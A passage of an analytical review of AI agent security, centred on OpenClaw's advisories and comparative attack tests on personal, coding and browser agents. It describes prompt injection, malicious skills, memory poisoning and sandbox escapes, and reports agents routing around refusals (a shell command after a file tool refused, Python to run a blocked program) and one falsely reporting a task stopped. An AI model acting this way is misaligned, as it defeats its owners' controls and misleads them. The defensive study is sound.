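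Another reply is that operating systems also gained functions before protections. In a 1972 report, Anderson complained that their designers had "never considered other than a benign environment". Li and colleagues describe the same sequence in agents, which gained most of an operating system's functions in about three years while their developers treated the model as a cooperative component. Pant and colleagues draw a similar parallel with buffer overflows, in which attackers get a computer to run data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain those attacks, using processors that block the execution of memory marked as data and programming languages that prevent the underlying error.

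This history shows that a structural problem can still shrink. It gives less support to the hope that ordinary bug fixes will eventually remove a project's flaws. According to Anderson's report, there is "little chance" of securing a system by retrofit if its designers had not planned for security from the start. The parallel with memory is also incomplete, because a processor can mark memory as data, but no equivalent mark is certain to stop current models from following instructions in data.

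The most precise reply is that a system can be secure even if one of its components is unreliable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this with a proof checker. It compares an agent with a hypothetical one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the hypothetical agent would not also reveal.

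In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and the email tells it to fetch a web address that contains the number. If the runtime withdraws web access when the agent first reads untrusted text, the model may obey the email, but the request fails. Dongol proves that this method prevents added leaks for any plan, provided that the runtime permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. It must do so no later than the first untrusted read, because an injection could use the tools before a later withdrawal. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's obedience does not depend on secrets or on the runtime's refusals.

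These conditions exclude much of what personal agents do. Dongol's agents follow a plan made before they read any untrusted text, while OpenClaw's model chooses each step as it runs. The theorem covers leaks but not sabotage. It also does not require the agent to be useful. An agent that had to reply to an email after reading it could not send the reply, and a runtime that blocked every action would count as secure. Still, the result refutes the claim that an agent cannot be secure while its model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

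### Limits of the model and limits of present designs

Only the instruction-data argument identifies a limit of the model. The evidence that current models have this limit is repeated observation and a proof that training alone provides no guarantee against it. Nobody has proved that every possible language model must have it, and a model with reliable labels showing where its input came from might avoid it.

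Hardy's and Anderson's arguments apply mostly to how agents are designed now. Developers can give an agent less authority for each task and enforce its rules in software instead of in the prompt, without waiting for a better model.

The confinement problem and Willison's trifecta mainly concern access. A designer can narrow the agent's outgoing channels or remove one of the trifecta's three elements, but an assistant that reads its owner's email and replies to it needs all three.

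## The vulnerability record of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's many published advisories can be used to check whether its flaws look like the mistakes of a rushed project and become less common as it ages. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that five advisories a year used to be annoying, and that "fifteen times a day breaks the process."

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the faulty operation happened and by the technique an attacker would use. For representative cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix to see what the developers had assumed.

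The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 came between March 1 and April 15. The daily rate was highest in the second wave, at between 12 and 13 advisories, compared with about 4 in the first and 5 in the third.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
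|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks who is connecting and passes requests between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Connect the agent to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Separates sandboxed commands from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
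| Skills and plugins | Extend what the agent can do | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | Host computer, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. These flaws matter because every other part relies on the gateway for decisions about whom to trust.

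In the study's February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy accounted for the most, 46. By April it had fallen to third, because the number of reports about the gateway and the message channels had grown much faster. Suwansathit and colleagues based their detailed case studies on the February snapshot, so the counts for individual causes below come from it.

### Senders with borrowed names

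For each chat service, an adapter (the piece of code that connects OpenClaw to that service) checks incoming messages against the owner's list of approved senders. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk did it like this:

1. The owner puts "alice" on the list, meaning the account whose permanent ID is alice.
2. A message arrives with two labels: the permanent ID, which the service assigned, and a display name, which the sender chose.
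3. The adapter accepts the message if either label is on the list.
4. Somebody else changes their display name to "alice", and the agent now takes orders from them.

The Telegram adapter had a variant of the same flaw. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, and users can also register a username and later give it up. If an approved contact gave up a username, the next person to claim it would also get access to the agent, perhaps without knowing it. In the February snapshot, 13 of the 35 channel advisories had this cause, including ones for Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage.

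The developers had accepted names on purpose, as a convenience. OpenClaw's automated tests included a passing check that the Telegram adapter accepted senders listed by username. Since the fix, the same test has checked that the adapter rejects them.

Many of the channel fixes only removed code. For Nextcloud Talk, the maintainers deleted the branch that compared display names. For Telegram, they also added a repair tool that looked up the usernames in existing settings and replaced them with account numbers. Without it, the fix would have locked out legitimate contacts. Ten more channel advisories concerned adapters that accepted incoming messages without checking the cryptographic signature that proves which service sent them. One of these gaps was an option that the documentation called "less secure".

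Suwansathit and colleagues argue that so many adapters, written independently for different services, are unlikely to share a mistake by chance. They blame the lack of a common identity check, and say that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 advisories. That seems right, but their claim that the adapters were written independently is weaker. All the adapters belong to one project, and the Nextcloud and Telegram functions printed in the paper have nearly the same layout and return the same fields. Someone adding a chat service would naturally start from an existing adapter, so the 13 advisories may come from a few copied decisions.

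The flaw also does not depend on language models, since a chat bot from 2015 with a list of approved users could have had it too.

### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw uses a filter to check commands against a list of permitted ones. The filter determines from a command's text which program it would start and with which options. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, then processes the same text by its own rules. When the two interpretations differ, the filter can allow a forbidden command.

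The maintainers fixed three such differences between February 22 and 24, as three separate bugs:

- **Broken lines:** Shells let people split a command across lines and join the pieces before running it. The filter didn't join them in the same way, so it could miss a second command nested inside the first.
- **Bundled tools:** Some programs contain many small tools and run whichever one the next word names. If an owner chose to always allow a command that went through such a bundle, OpenClaw could remember the bundle instead of the tool, and the approval then covered other commands.
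- **Shortened options:** Many tools accept abbreviated option names. The filter blocked a dangerous option under its full name and let the abbreviation through.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-27566* (2026) records a related flaw, also fixed in February, in which the filter failed to look inside chains of programs used to start other programs.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three bugs to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to establish what it will do. They suggest either making the filter interpret commands the way the shell does or skipping the shell and starting one named program with a fixed list of arguments. Skipping the shell is the more thorough remedy for broken lines, but it doesn't help with abbreviations, because the program itself interprets those.

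These bugs offer a rare chance to see whether a fix lasted, because OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the security notes for version 2.0, appeared about six months later. Its fixes include new approval requirements for commands with escaped line breaks, for abbreviated options that pass code to an interpreter, and for commands hidden behind wrapper programs. Some of these changes may be precautions rather than repairs, but the same kinds of gap needed attention again in other places, as the structural explanation predicts.

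The February fixes mostly made the filter recognize particular tricks, whereas version 2.0 more often stops when it can't interpret a command. If the filter can't determine what a wrapper will start, OpenClaw asks a person, and it blocks some wrappers that it has no model for. This should work better against tricks nobody has thought of yet, but it also interrupts the owner more often.

### Ordinary errors and the design behind them

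Most of the 470 advisories describe errors that programmers have known about for decades and that are not specific to AI agents. They include missing authorization checks, file paths that lead out of the permitted folder, and size limits checked only after the software had allocated the memory. The fixes that only deleted code are further evidence of haste, since the safe version was available from the start and would have been shorter. Suwansathit and colleagues say that developers had passed over the correct implementation for convenience or for lack of a proper threat model.

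Other fixes added protections that had been missing altogether. OpenClaw builds its sandbox with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. It used to pass the sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence the settings could request a container with access to the host computer. Before the fix, which added 691 lines and removed 6, the isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults.

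On the evidence so far, the immaturity explanation looks strong. Suwansathit and colleagues object that the errors recur because OpenClaw's layers make their trust decisions separately. Their best example combines weaknesses that the advisories rated as moderate or high on their own:

1. A tool call could specify the address of the gateway that the runtime should connect to, and the runtime sent its access token to that address. An attacker who controlled the address got the token.
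2. Whoever held the token could send commands to the process that runs programs on the owner's computer.
3. Those commands included one that rewrote the list of approved programs.

Together, these weaknesses allowed a single tool call to run arbitrary commands on the computer. Each of the developers' assumptions was reasonable on its own. For example, letting someone who can already run commands also edit the rules about commands adds little risk, as long as nobody has stolen their token.

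The example is good evidence about OpenClaw but weaker about agents in general, because the study covers one project and has no comparison group. The paper proposes a common policy check based on who started each request and what is being requested, which is close to what Anderson wanted from operating systems in 1972.

The flaws in the model's context are harder to eliminate by design. When OpenClaw began to label messages from other agents, it recorded each message's origin as an outside user, another session or the system itself. Ordinary software can enforce rules based on this label. For example, the code that builds the agent's long-term memory now skips messages from other sessions. The model, however, receives the label as a short note before the message, which makes it more likely to treat the message with suspicion but doesn't guarantee that it will.

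### The audit of September 2026

If immaturity explained OpenClaw's flaws, they should have been milder by September, when the project had paid staff and a release process with several checks. The security company Trail of Bits had by then audited the code as part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as AI-assisted research with expert human review. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's blog announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities and rated 2 as high, 16 as medium, 6 as low and none as critical. The maintainers fixed all the actionable ones in version 2.0 and in a long-term support release.

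This is a clear improvement on the spring. In the April data, 54 of the 121 gateway advisories (45%) were rated critical or high, compared with 2 of the 24 (8%) in the audit. The comparison is rough because different people chose what to examine and how to rate it. OpenAI also employs Steinberger and supports the project, so the audit wasn't fully independent. Still, a team of specialists with strong AI tools looked for serious flaws and found few.

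ClawBeat lists the causes that kept recurring:

- **Lost permissions:** Restrictions on a request didn't always carry over to its later steps.
- **Several names for one thing:** OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same entity, and treated the names inconsistently.
- **Checks on the wrong object:** The software checked one resource or action and then used another.
- **Access that outlived its withdrawal:** Long-running jobs need fresh permission checks, or they can continue with access that the owner has already revoked.

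Other advisories from 2026 give examples of such errors. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) describes webhook secrets for Slack and Zalo that could still work after the owner had reloaded the secrets. NixOS tracks a flaw in which a mismatch between two environments let callers exceed their approved permissions. The September 26 entries on stack.watch, a site that follows a US government vulnerability database, include three more flaws. In the first, OpenClaw checked that a path was safe before a file operation in the sandbox, but an attacker who was quick enough could redirect the path before the operation ran. In the second, a command for Google Meet started programs without going through the usual approval. The third affected people who approved actions by reacting to a message in the chat app Signal. OpenClaw could attach the reaction to the wrong message, so a reaction to unrelated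 text could approve a pending action on the computer.

These flaws are subtler than the earlier mistake with display names, which someone who had read Nextcloud's documentation could have spotted in one function. Finding most of these flaws requires following a request through several components. This roughly fits the structural explanation, in which a project's simple bugs are fixed first and those involving interactions between components remain.

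Stale permissions and mismatched checks occur in any large system that passes requests between its parts, not only in agents. An always-on agent probably creates more chances for them, because one message from its owner can start a timed job, a second agent and a command on another machine, all of which may still be running after the owner's permissions have changed. Better engineering can fix the problems at each handover, but there are many handovers, and new features tend to add more.

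### What version 2.0 changed

Several changes in version 2.0 address these causes. According to the OpenClaw notes, an approval now applies only to the exact command, session and person it was given for. If an approved command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the review. Removing a device ends its existing access. Scheduled and delegated jobs keep the restrictions they started with, and banning a tool blocks it under all its names.

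The notes also list a shared component that grades how reliably each chat service identifies a sender, and a warning about listing approved senders by names that can change. The component is close to the common identity check that Suwansathit and colleagues called for in April. If it works, much of the weakness they called structural came from a design that one project could replace within a year.

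Owners also got more control over what an agent may do. Each session can have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can grant full access. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that setup now blocks a network installation that would expose the agent without authentication.

The maintainers disclose most of the remaining gaps. Sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions unless somebody chooses a new mode. An approved script can still start an interpreter or load other code whose behavior the approval doesn't cover. The new roles for people who share an installation do not isolate hostile users from one another. OpenClaw keeps protected passwords and keys out of the text the model sees but stores them unencrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security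 dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. A command that runs with the owner's full rights could presumably read them.

The sandbox is still off by default, as TechSpot also reports. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), a summary of a blog post, describes an October test in which a user ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's built-in security audit rated the small model's web access without a sandbox as a critical issue. One person's test of one weak model is little evidence of how often agents do this, but it fits the documented default.

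Immaturity does not easily explain this default. The maintainers know about it, their audit tool warns about it in some configurations, and they left it in place while changing every part of the software around it. A likely reason is that a sandbox interferes with what people want the agent to do on their computers. Steinberger acknowledges on the OpenClaw blog that some of the earlier hardening "cost regular users features", mostly to stop threats that few of them would face.

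Version 2.0 also complicates the idea that OpenClaw is maturing. According to OpenClaw, the release contained more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever merged, and 569 of its 933 contributors were new. The release introduced shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, so the software must now keep more people's permissions apart. The project is older and better staffed than it was in February, but much of its code is new. Fewer flaws in September would therefore be weak evidence of how many to expect the following spring.

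### Why the totals are hard to read

Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities vary with what is counted. OpenClaw's own figures list 1,309 reports on GitHub between January 10 and April 30. The maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, and some of those closures were controversial. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), by a critic of the project, found that the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, had 413 published records naming OpenClaw on May 6. stack.watch later listed 608 records for OpenClaw itself, the newest dated September 26.

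The last two figures are only roughly comparable, because the sites search for OpenClaw in different ways. Taken at face value, they imply between one and two new records a day over the summer, far below the pace of the spring. Some lists also contain the same flaw twice. Corgea, which helps companies check their software for known flaws, lists several entries marked "Duplicate Advisory". An entry may also concern very few people. One of the 31 flaws in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026) affected only owners who had added a particular sorting program to the list of safe tools.

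OpenClaw's fame also distorts its vulnerability record. In February, the day after Steinberger joined OpenAI, Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* announced that the security company AISLE had disclosed 15 OpenClaw flaws, more than anyone else. When companies advertise such rankings, a famous project will collect more advisories than an obscure one with equally bad code.

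AI has also made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in its first week. The maintainer of one project told Trail of Bits that it had found 9 new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the code had been through a professional audit the year before and countless AI audits since. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar exercise by Anthropic across 25 projects, which averaged about 20 issues per project. Those issues aren't necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities, so the comparison is rough, but 24 flaws in a program as large as OpenClaw don't look exceptional beside that average.

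The drop in vulnerability reports that Steinberger described came while the tools for finding flaws were improving. It is therefore better evidence of safer code than it would be if the tools had stayed the same.

Some prompt injections fall outside OpenClaw's definition of a vulnerability, so no count includes them. Those attacks could still work even if OpenClaw had no open advisories.

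## Comparative tests of independently built agents

OpenClaw's advisories cannot show how many of its problems are peculiar to it. The most direct way to find out is to run the same attacks on several independently built agents. If one project accepts senders by display name, its developers may have been careless. But carelessness is a poor explanation when several teams that share no code leave the same gap, because careless people usually make different mistakes.

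A flaw found in every agent must have a common cause, but the cause isn't necessarily permanent. It could be a limit of language models, a design that all the developers copied, or the newness of the industry.

### Sixteen attacks on four personal agents

Pirch and colleagues, whose threat model treats the language model as untrusted, ran the most careful test of personal agents in the spring of 2026. They sorted the available agents into four categories and took the most popular project on GitHub from each:

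- **OpenClaw** aims for broad functionality.
- **IronClaw** reimplements the OpenClaw concept with security as the main goal, and runs many of its tools in a sandbox.
- **Nanobot** is deliberately small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
- **NemoClaw** runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container and filters its network connections.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean snapshot before every attack so that nothing left over from an earlier one could affect the result. They used a monitor in the Linux kernel to check what the agent had done, rather than relying on its own account. The monitor recorded events such as file writes and network connections, including those of any program the agent started. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in at least one of three trials. All four agents used the same model,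 Qwen3.5-122B, with mostly default settings, but the researchers switched on Nanobot's sandbox because the project's documentation recommends it.

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
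| The agent's own code and settings, and secrets on the computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

The gap between OpenClaw and the others supports the immaturity explanation. Pirch and colleagues attribute part of OpenClaw's result to immature code. For example, one component of its security audit searched for a dangerous kind of function call but recognized only one layout of the code, so it missed calls written in any other. Sandboxing explains much of the rest of the gap. Nanobot blocked all five attacks in the third row with its sandbox on, while OpenClaw, whose sandbox is off by default, blocked none. IronClaw's low total slightly overstates its security, since four attacks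 did not apply to it, mostly because it has fewer features.

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user got the agent to reveal a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the attacker got the agent to message someone who had never contacted it. The agents are designed mainly to reply to people, but none had a rule that stopped them from writing to anyone else.

Neither failure looks like a limit of language models. A runtime can store each user's conversations separately and load only those of the person asking. It can also check each recipient against a list, but a strict list would stop the agent from writing to anyone new, and many owners want it to be able to do that.

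Ten of the 16 attacks were stopped by at least one agent. Of the other six, four did not apply to IronClaw and two worked on every agent. Pirch and colleagues conclude that developers could improve security considerably just by combining protections that different projects already use.

NemoClaw combines only some defenses. It wraps OpenClaw in a container and a network filter, which stopped four of the five attacks on code, settings and secrets. It was also the only agent that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory succeeded, because they take place inside OpenClaw, which the wrapper leaves unchanged.

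### The same agents with other models

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. The figures for these tests are the number of successful attacks out of all 16, in most cases with the original wording.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 (one after rewording) |
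| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers take this as confirmation that the attacks target the agents' architecture rather than the model. That conclusion is fair for IronClaw, whose score hardly changed, but much less convincing for OpenClaw, whose score went from 16 to 5 when only the model changed. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw did slightly better than the agent built for security, and neither of the two "universal" attacks worked on both. Of the two agents, only OpenClaw let the attacker read another user's data, and only IronClaw let the attacker send unauthorized messages.

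A model's refusal is much weaker protection than a rule in the runtime. IronClaw blocked an attempt to collect stored credentials with all four models, while in OpenClaw the same attempt worked with two models and failed with the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to reveal another user's secret until a simple prompt injection changed its answer. In IronClaw, GPT-5.5 read the secret but redacted it from its reply. The researchers stopped adapting their attacks to save money, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 5 times out of 16.

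In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also made the opposite comparison, keeping the model and changing the runtime. They ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. With the model Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread from one computer to others succeeded about 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, a service from the Chinese company Moonshot. Since KimiClaw is built on OpenClaw and used the same model, Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to the product's deeper tool use and looser controls. The model also made a difference, with data theft succeeding in 20% of cases when OpenClaw used Kimi K2.5 and in none when it used GPT-5.4 Mini. The test cases covered 13 categories of attack, with only about 16 cases per category on average, so only the large differences are meaningful.

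All six products were vulnerable to attempts to explore their surroundings by listing accounts or finding other machines on the network. These attempts succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. System administrators do the same things every day, so a filter that blocked them would interfere with legitimate work. This weakness is closer to a structural problem that comes from giving agents useful access.

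### Coding agents against an operating-systems textbook

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues had left out: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents were made by three rival companies with large security teams, so any flaws they shared would be hard to blame on rushed amateur work.

The researchers started from a list of 116 mechanisms in standard operating-systems textbooks, such as process identifiers, memory limits and file locks. They looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and code, and in the research literature. Only 11 worked as they do in an operating system, and 65 had no counterpart. Another 26 existed in a weakened form that depended on the model's cooperation or on a check the agent could bypass. The remaining 14 worked too differently for ordinary operating-system reasoning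 to apply.

The 65 missing mechanisms should not be counted as 65 vulnerabilities, because the list includes tools such as debuggers, whose absence harms nobody directly, and the operating system that the agent runs on already has most of these protections. Li and colleagues also judged 84 of the mechanisms by analysis alone. Still, agents had nearly all the functions on the list, such as starting programs and saving files, and mostly lacked protections, such as limits on resources and a log that the logged program cannot alter.

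To check their analysis, Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol made the decisions. The scripted runs are especially useful because they show what the runtime blocks regardless of what the model decides. They therefore avoid the uncertainty that appeared in OpenClaw's results when the model was changed. The experimental results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and refined it for 7. The researchers had classified the other two as missing but found a weak version of each.

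### Checks on a tool and checks on a process

The most important result is that the coding agents often put a rule about files inside one tool. An operating system instead attaches the rule to a process, meaning a running program, so it holds however that program tries to reach the file.

Gemini CLI's file tool, for example, refused to write outside the project folder, even after the user had turned off approvals. But the agent could also run commands, which access files through the operating system without going through the file tool's check. The operating system treats a command like any other program with the user's rights. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file by running a command, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

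When the model met an obstacle, it used another available tool, with no attacker involved. An attacker who can influence the model could presumably rely on the same behavior.

With approvals turned off, commands could write outside the project folder in Claude Code and Codex CLI too, though in these two agents the file tools also allowed it. In their more cautious modes, Claude Code asked the user, and Codex CLI relied on a sandbox in the operating system's kernel, which restricts the whole process. Codex CLI therefore already had the stronger kind of check, but users lost it when they chose the most permissive mode.

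Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but commands run by any of the three products could reach an internal host without that check.

Li and colleagues found other weaknesses in all three products. When a user resumed a saved session, each product loaded a forged entry in the session file as if the user had written it, in all eight runs per product. This attack requires permission to change the file, but with approvals off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records. Helper agents also received the full permissions of the agent that started them in all 45 runs, although an operating system can start a program with fewer permissions than its parent.

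The vendors differed in other respects, and none did best in all of them. Codex CLI reliably stopped a background task. Claude Code reported that a task had stopped while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. When a helper agent put a false sender name in its report, Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted the report so that the name could not pass for a real label, but Codex CLI did not. These failures look like unfinished work that better engineering could fix.

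A larger comparison, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. It gave six coding agents ordinary programming tasks and planted misleading instructions in the project's files and tools. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. In one group of tasks, the planted instructions called for writing or deleting files outside the permitted folders, and the researchers measured how often each agent did so with its path restriction off and on.

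| Product | Attack success, restriction off | Attack success, restriction on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0% |
| gptme | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini CLI | (always on) | 95% |
| GitHub Copilot | (always on) | 90% |

In Qwen Code, the sixth product, the restriction lowered the rate by only 2.5 percentage points. So the restriction stopped every attack in two products and almost none in the other four. Zhu and colleagues do not test why, but the restriction probably covers one route to the file and leaves another open, as Li and colleagues found. They saw something similar with commands. Qwen Code refused to run a program that was not on the permitted list, and the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list.

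A flaw can therefore be almost universal among coding agents and still be fixable. The researchers could turn the restriction on and off in four products, and with it off, nearly every one of these attacks worked in all four. With it on, Codex CLI and gptme stopped all of the attacks, and the share of legitimate work they completed changed by no more than about two percentage points.

### Flaws in products from large vendors

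Reports from security researchers suggest that widely used products share other flaws too. These reports are less systematic than the controlled tests, since researchers publish the attacks that worked, but they cover products as customers use them.

In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a six-month study of code editors with built-in AI agents. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, and Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that every product in the study was vulnerable, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The flaws involved long-standing editor features that react automatically to certain files. These features were acceptable when programmers wrote the files, but an agent influenced by a stranger can write them too. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that the makers "effectively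 ignore the base software" in their threat models. Developers can correct this design mistake without a better model.

Browser agents have a comparable problem with the same-origin policy, the rule that has kept one website from reading another's data since 1995. An agent that works across several sites can carry information between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Priyadarshini's *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (2026) gives the same figure. The attack failed on the other three, either because their makers had built better defenses or because their agents could do less.

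Two more attacks worked across several vendors' browsers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX got a range of AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to ignore their safety rules. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a malicious browser extension can manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude extension.

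Skills are a weak point in coding agents as well as in OpenClaw. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 2,826 malicious skill files that hid harmful commands behind harmless descriptions. When actions were approved automatically, the attacks succeeded in about 96% of runs with Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% with Qwen Code.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that researchers got around the sandboxes of four coding tools from large vendors in July 2026. Other attacks that month did not involve sandboxes. The best documented one concerns Claude for Chrome, an extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. It began with an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, which let other extensions send Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers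 to a fixed set of tasks.

The security company Manifold then found that the extension started these tasks when it registered a click, without checking whether a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) says that Manifold reported the flaw on May 21 and that the attack still worked eight versions later. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed both mechanisms in the version that was current in mid-July. By default the user still had to approve the task, but anyone who had chosen "Act without asking" got no warning.

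This case fits neither explanation well. A missing check on a click is an ordinary programming error, and exploiting it does not require deceiving the model. ShadowPrompt, another flaw in the same extension, was also a conventional web bug, in a component from another company. According to BeyondMachines, it affected versions before one released in January. So even a leading AI company makes the kind of mistake that the immaturity explanation attributes to small projects. But the May fix closed one route to the data and left another open, as the structural explanation predicts. The damage also depended on the extension's access to the user's mail, as it would in any product with the same abilities.

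Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four attacks on agents over about ten days that month and says they share one flaw, which seems true only in a broad sense. Poisoned memory, another of the four, works differently from a fake click. In the version that TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes, an agent reads hidden text on a web page, stores it as a fact, and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Both attacks work because the agent can't tell where a request or a fact came from. Anthropic can fix the click with a few lines of ordinary code, but an agent that learns from the web has to judge which pages are reliable.

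### How independent the agents really are

Shared failures suggest a structural cause only to the extent that the products are independent, and some clearly are not. The study by Pirch and colleagues includes NemoClaw, which contains OpenClaw. The other three agents in the study share a third failure, fetching any web address on request, which NemoClaw's filter prevented. Five of the six products that Wang and colleagues tested are also built on OpenClaw.

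IronClaw and Nanobot have their own code, but both appeared about ten weeks after OpenClaw, among the projects it inspired, and may have adopted its practice of putting everything into one context. The editors in IDEsaster were vulnerable through features of their underlying software, which several products can share. The browsers in the BragJack report likewise all build on Google's Chromium. The coding agents are better evidence, because Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI come from competing vendors and predate OpenClaw. Even these vendors use common standards for tools and skills and can study one another's products.

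The products are also linked by being tested with the same model. This is good experimental practice, because any differences then come from the runtime, but if all the products fail, the model may be the reason. Only the scripted runs by Li and colleagues rule this out completely. Replacing a product's usual model can also make the product look worse than it is. Claude Code with a model from OpenAI or a Chinese developer lacks whatever resistance Anthropic has trained into Claude, so these results describe the runtime and not the whole product that people buy.

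Both operating-system studies looked for protections that operating systems have, so they were bound to find some missing. They could not reveal protections that agents have and operating systems don't need. Closed-source agents are harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues tried to determine which of ten security features each of 40 coding agents had, but couldn't tell in 53% of the checks on closed-source agents.

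The hardest confound to remove is age, because every agent in these tests is new. When Pirch and colleagues ran their attacks, OpenClaw was about five months old and the others were newer. If all of them lack a particular protection, their developers may not have had time to build it.

The coding agents differ more in age, so they allow a rough check of whether older agents are safer. Among the six that Zhu and colleagues attacked, gptme is the oldest, from August 2023, and Qwen Code the youngest, from July 2025. When agents were limited to a list of permitted commands, attacks succeeded 95% of the time in gptme and 18% in Qwen Code, but with path restrictions, gptme was among the best and Qwen Code among the worst. Age alone evidently doesn't make an agent safer, at least over two years and in six products. The amount of development work may matter more, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen Code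 had nearly four times as many recorded code changes as gptme, which fits the results for permitted commands but not those for path restrictions.

Repeating the attacks on the same agents after a few years of development would be a much better test. OpenClaw would be a good agent to start with. Pirch and colleagues attacked a version from April 2026, so some of their 16 attacks may no longer work on version 2.0.

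## Attack experiments on the models

Pirch and colleagues made OpenClaw much harder to attack by changing only its model. If models keep improving, prompt injection might fade without anyone redesigning the agents. Most of the evidence on this comes from model developers and the security firms they work with. The best models now resist nearly all the attacks in the standard tests, but real attackers can invent new ones.

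### How researchers measure resistance

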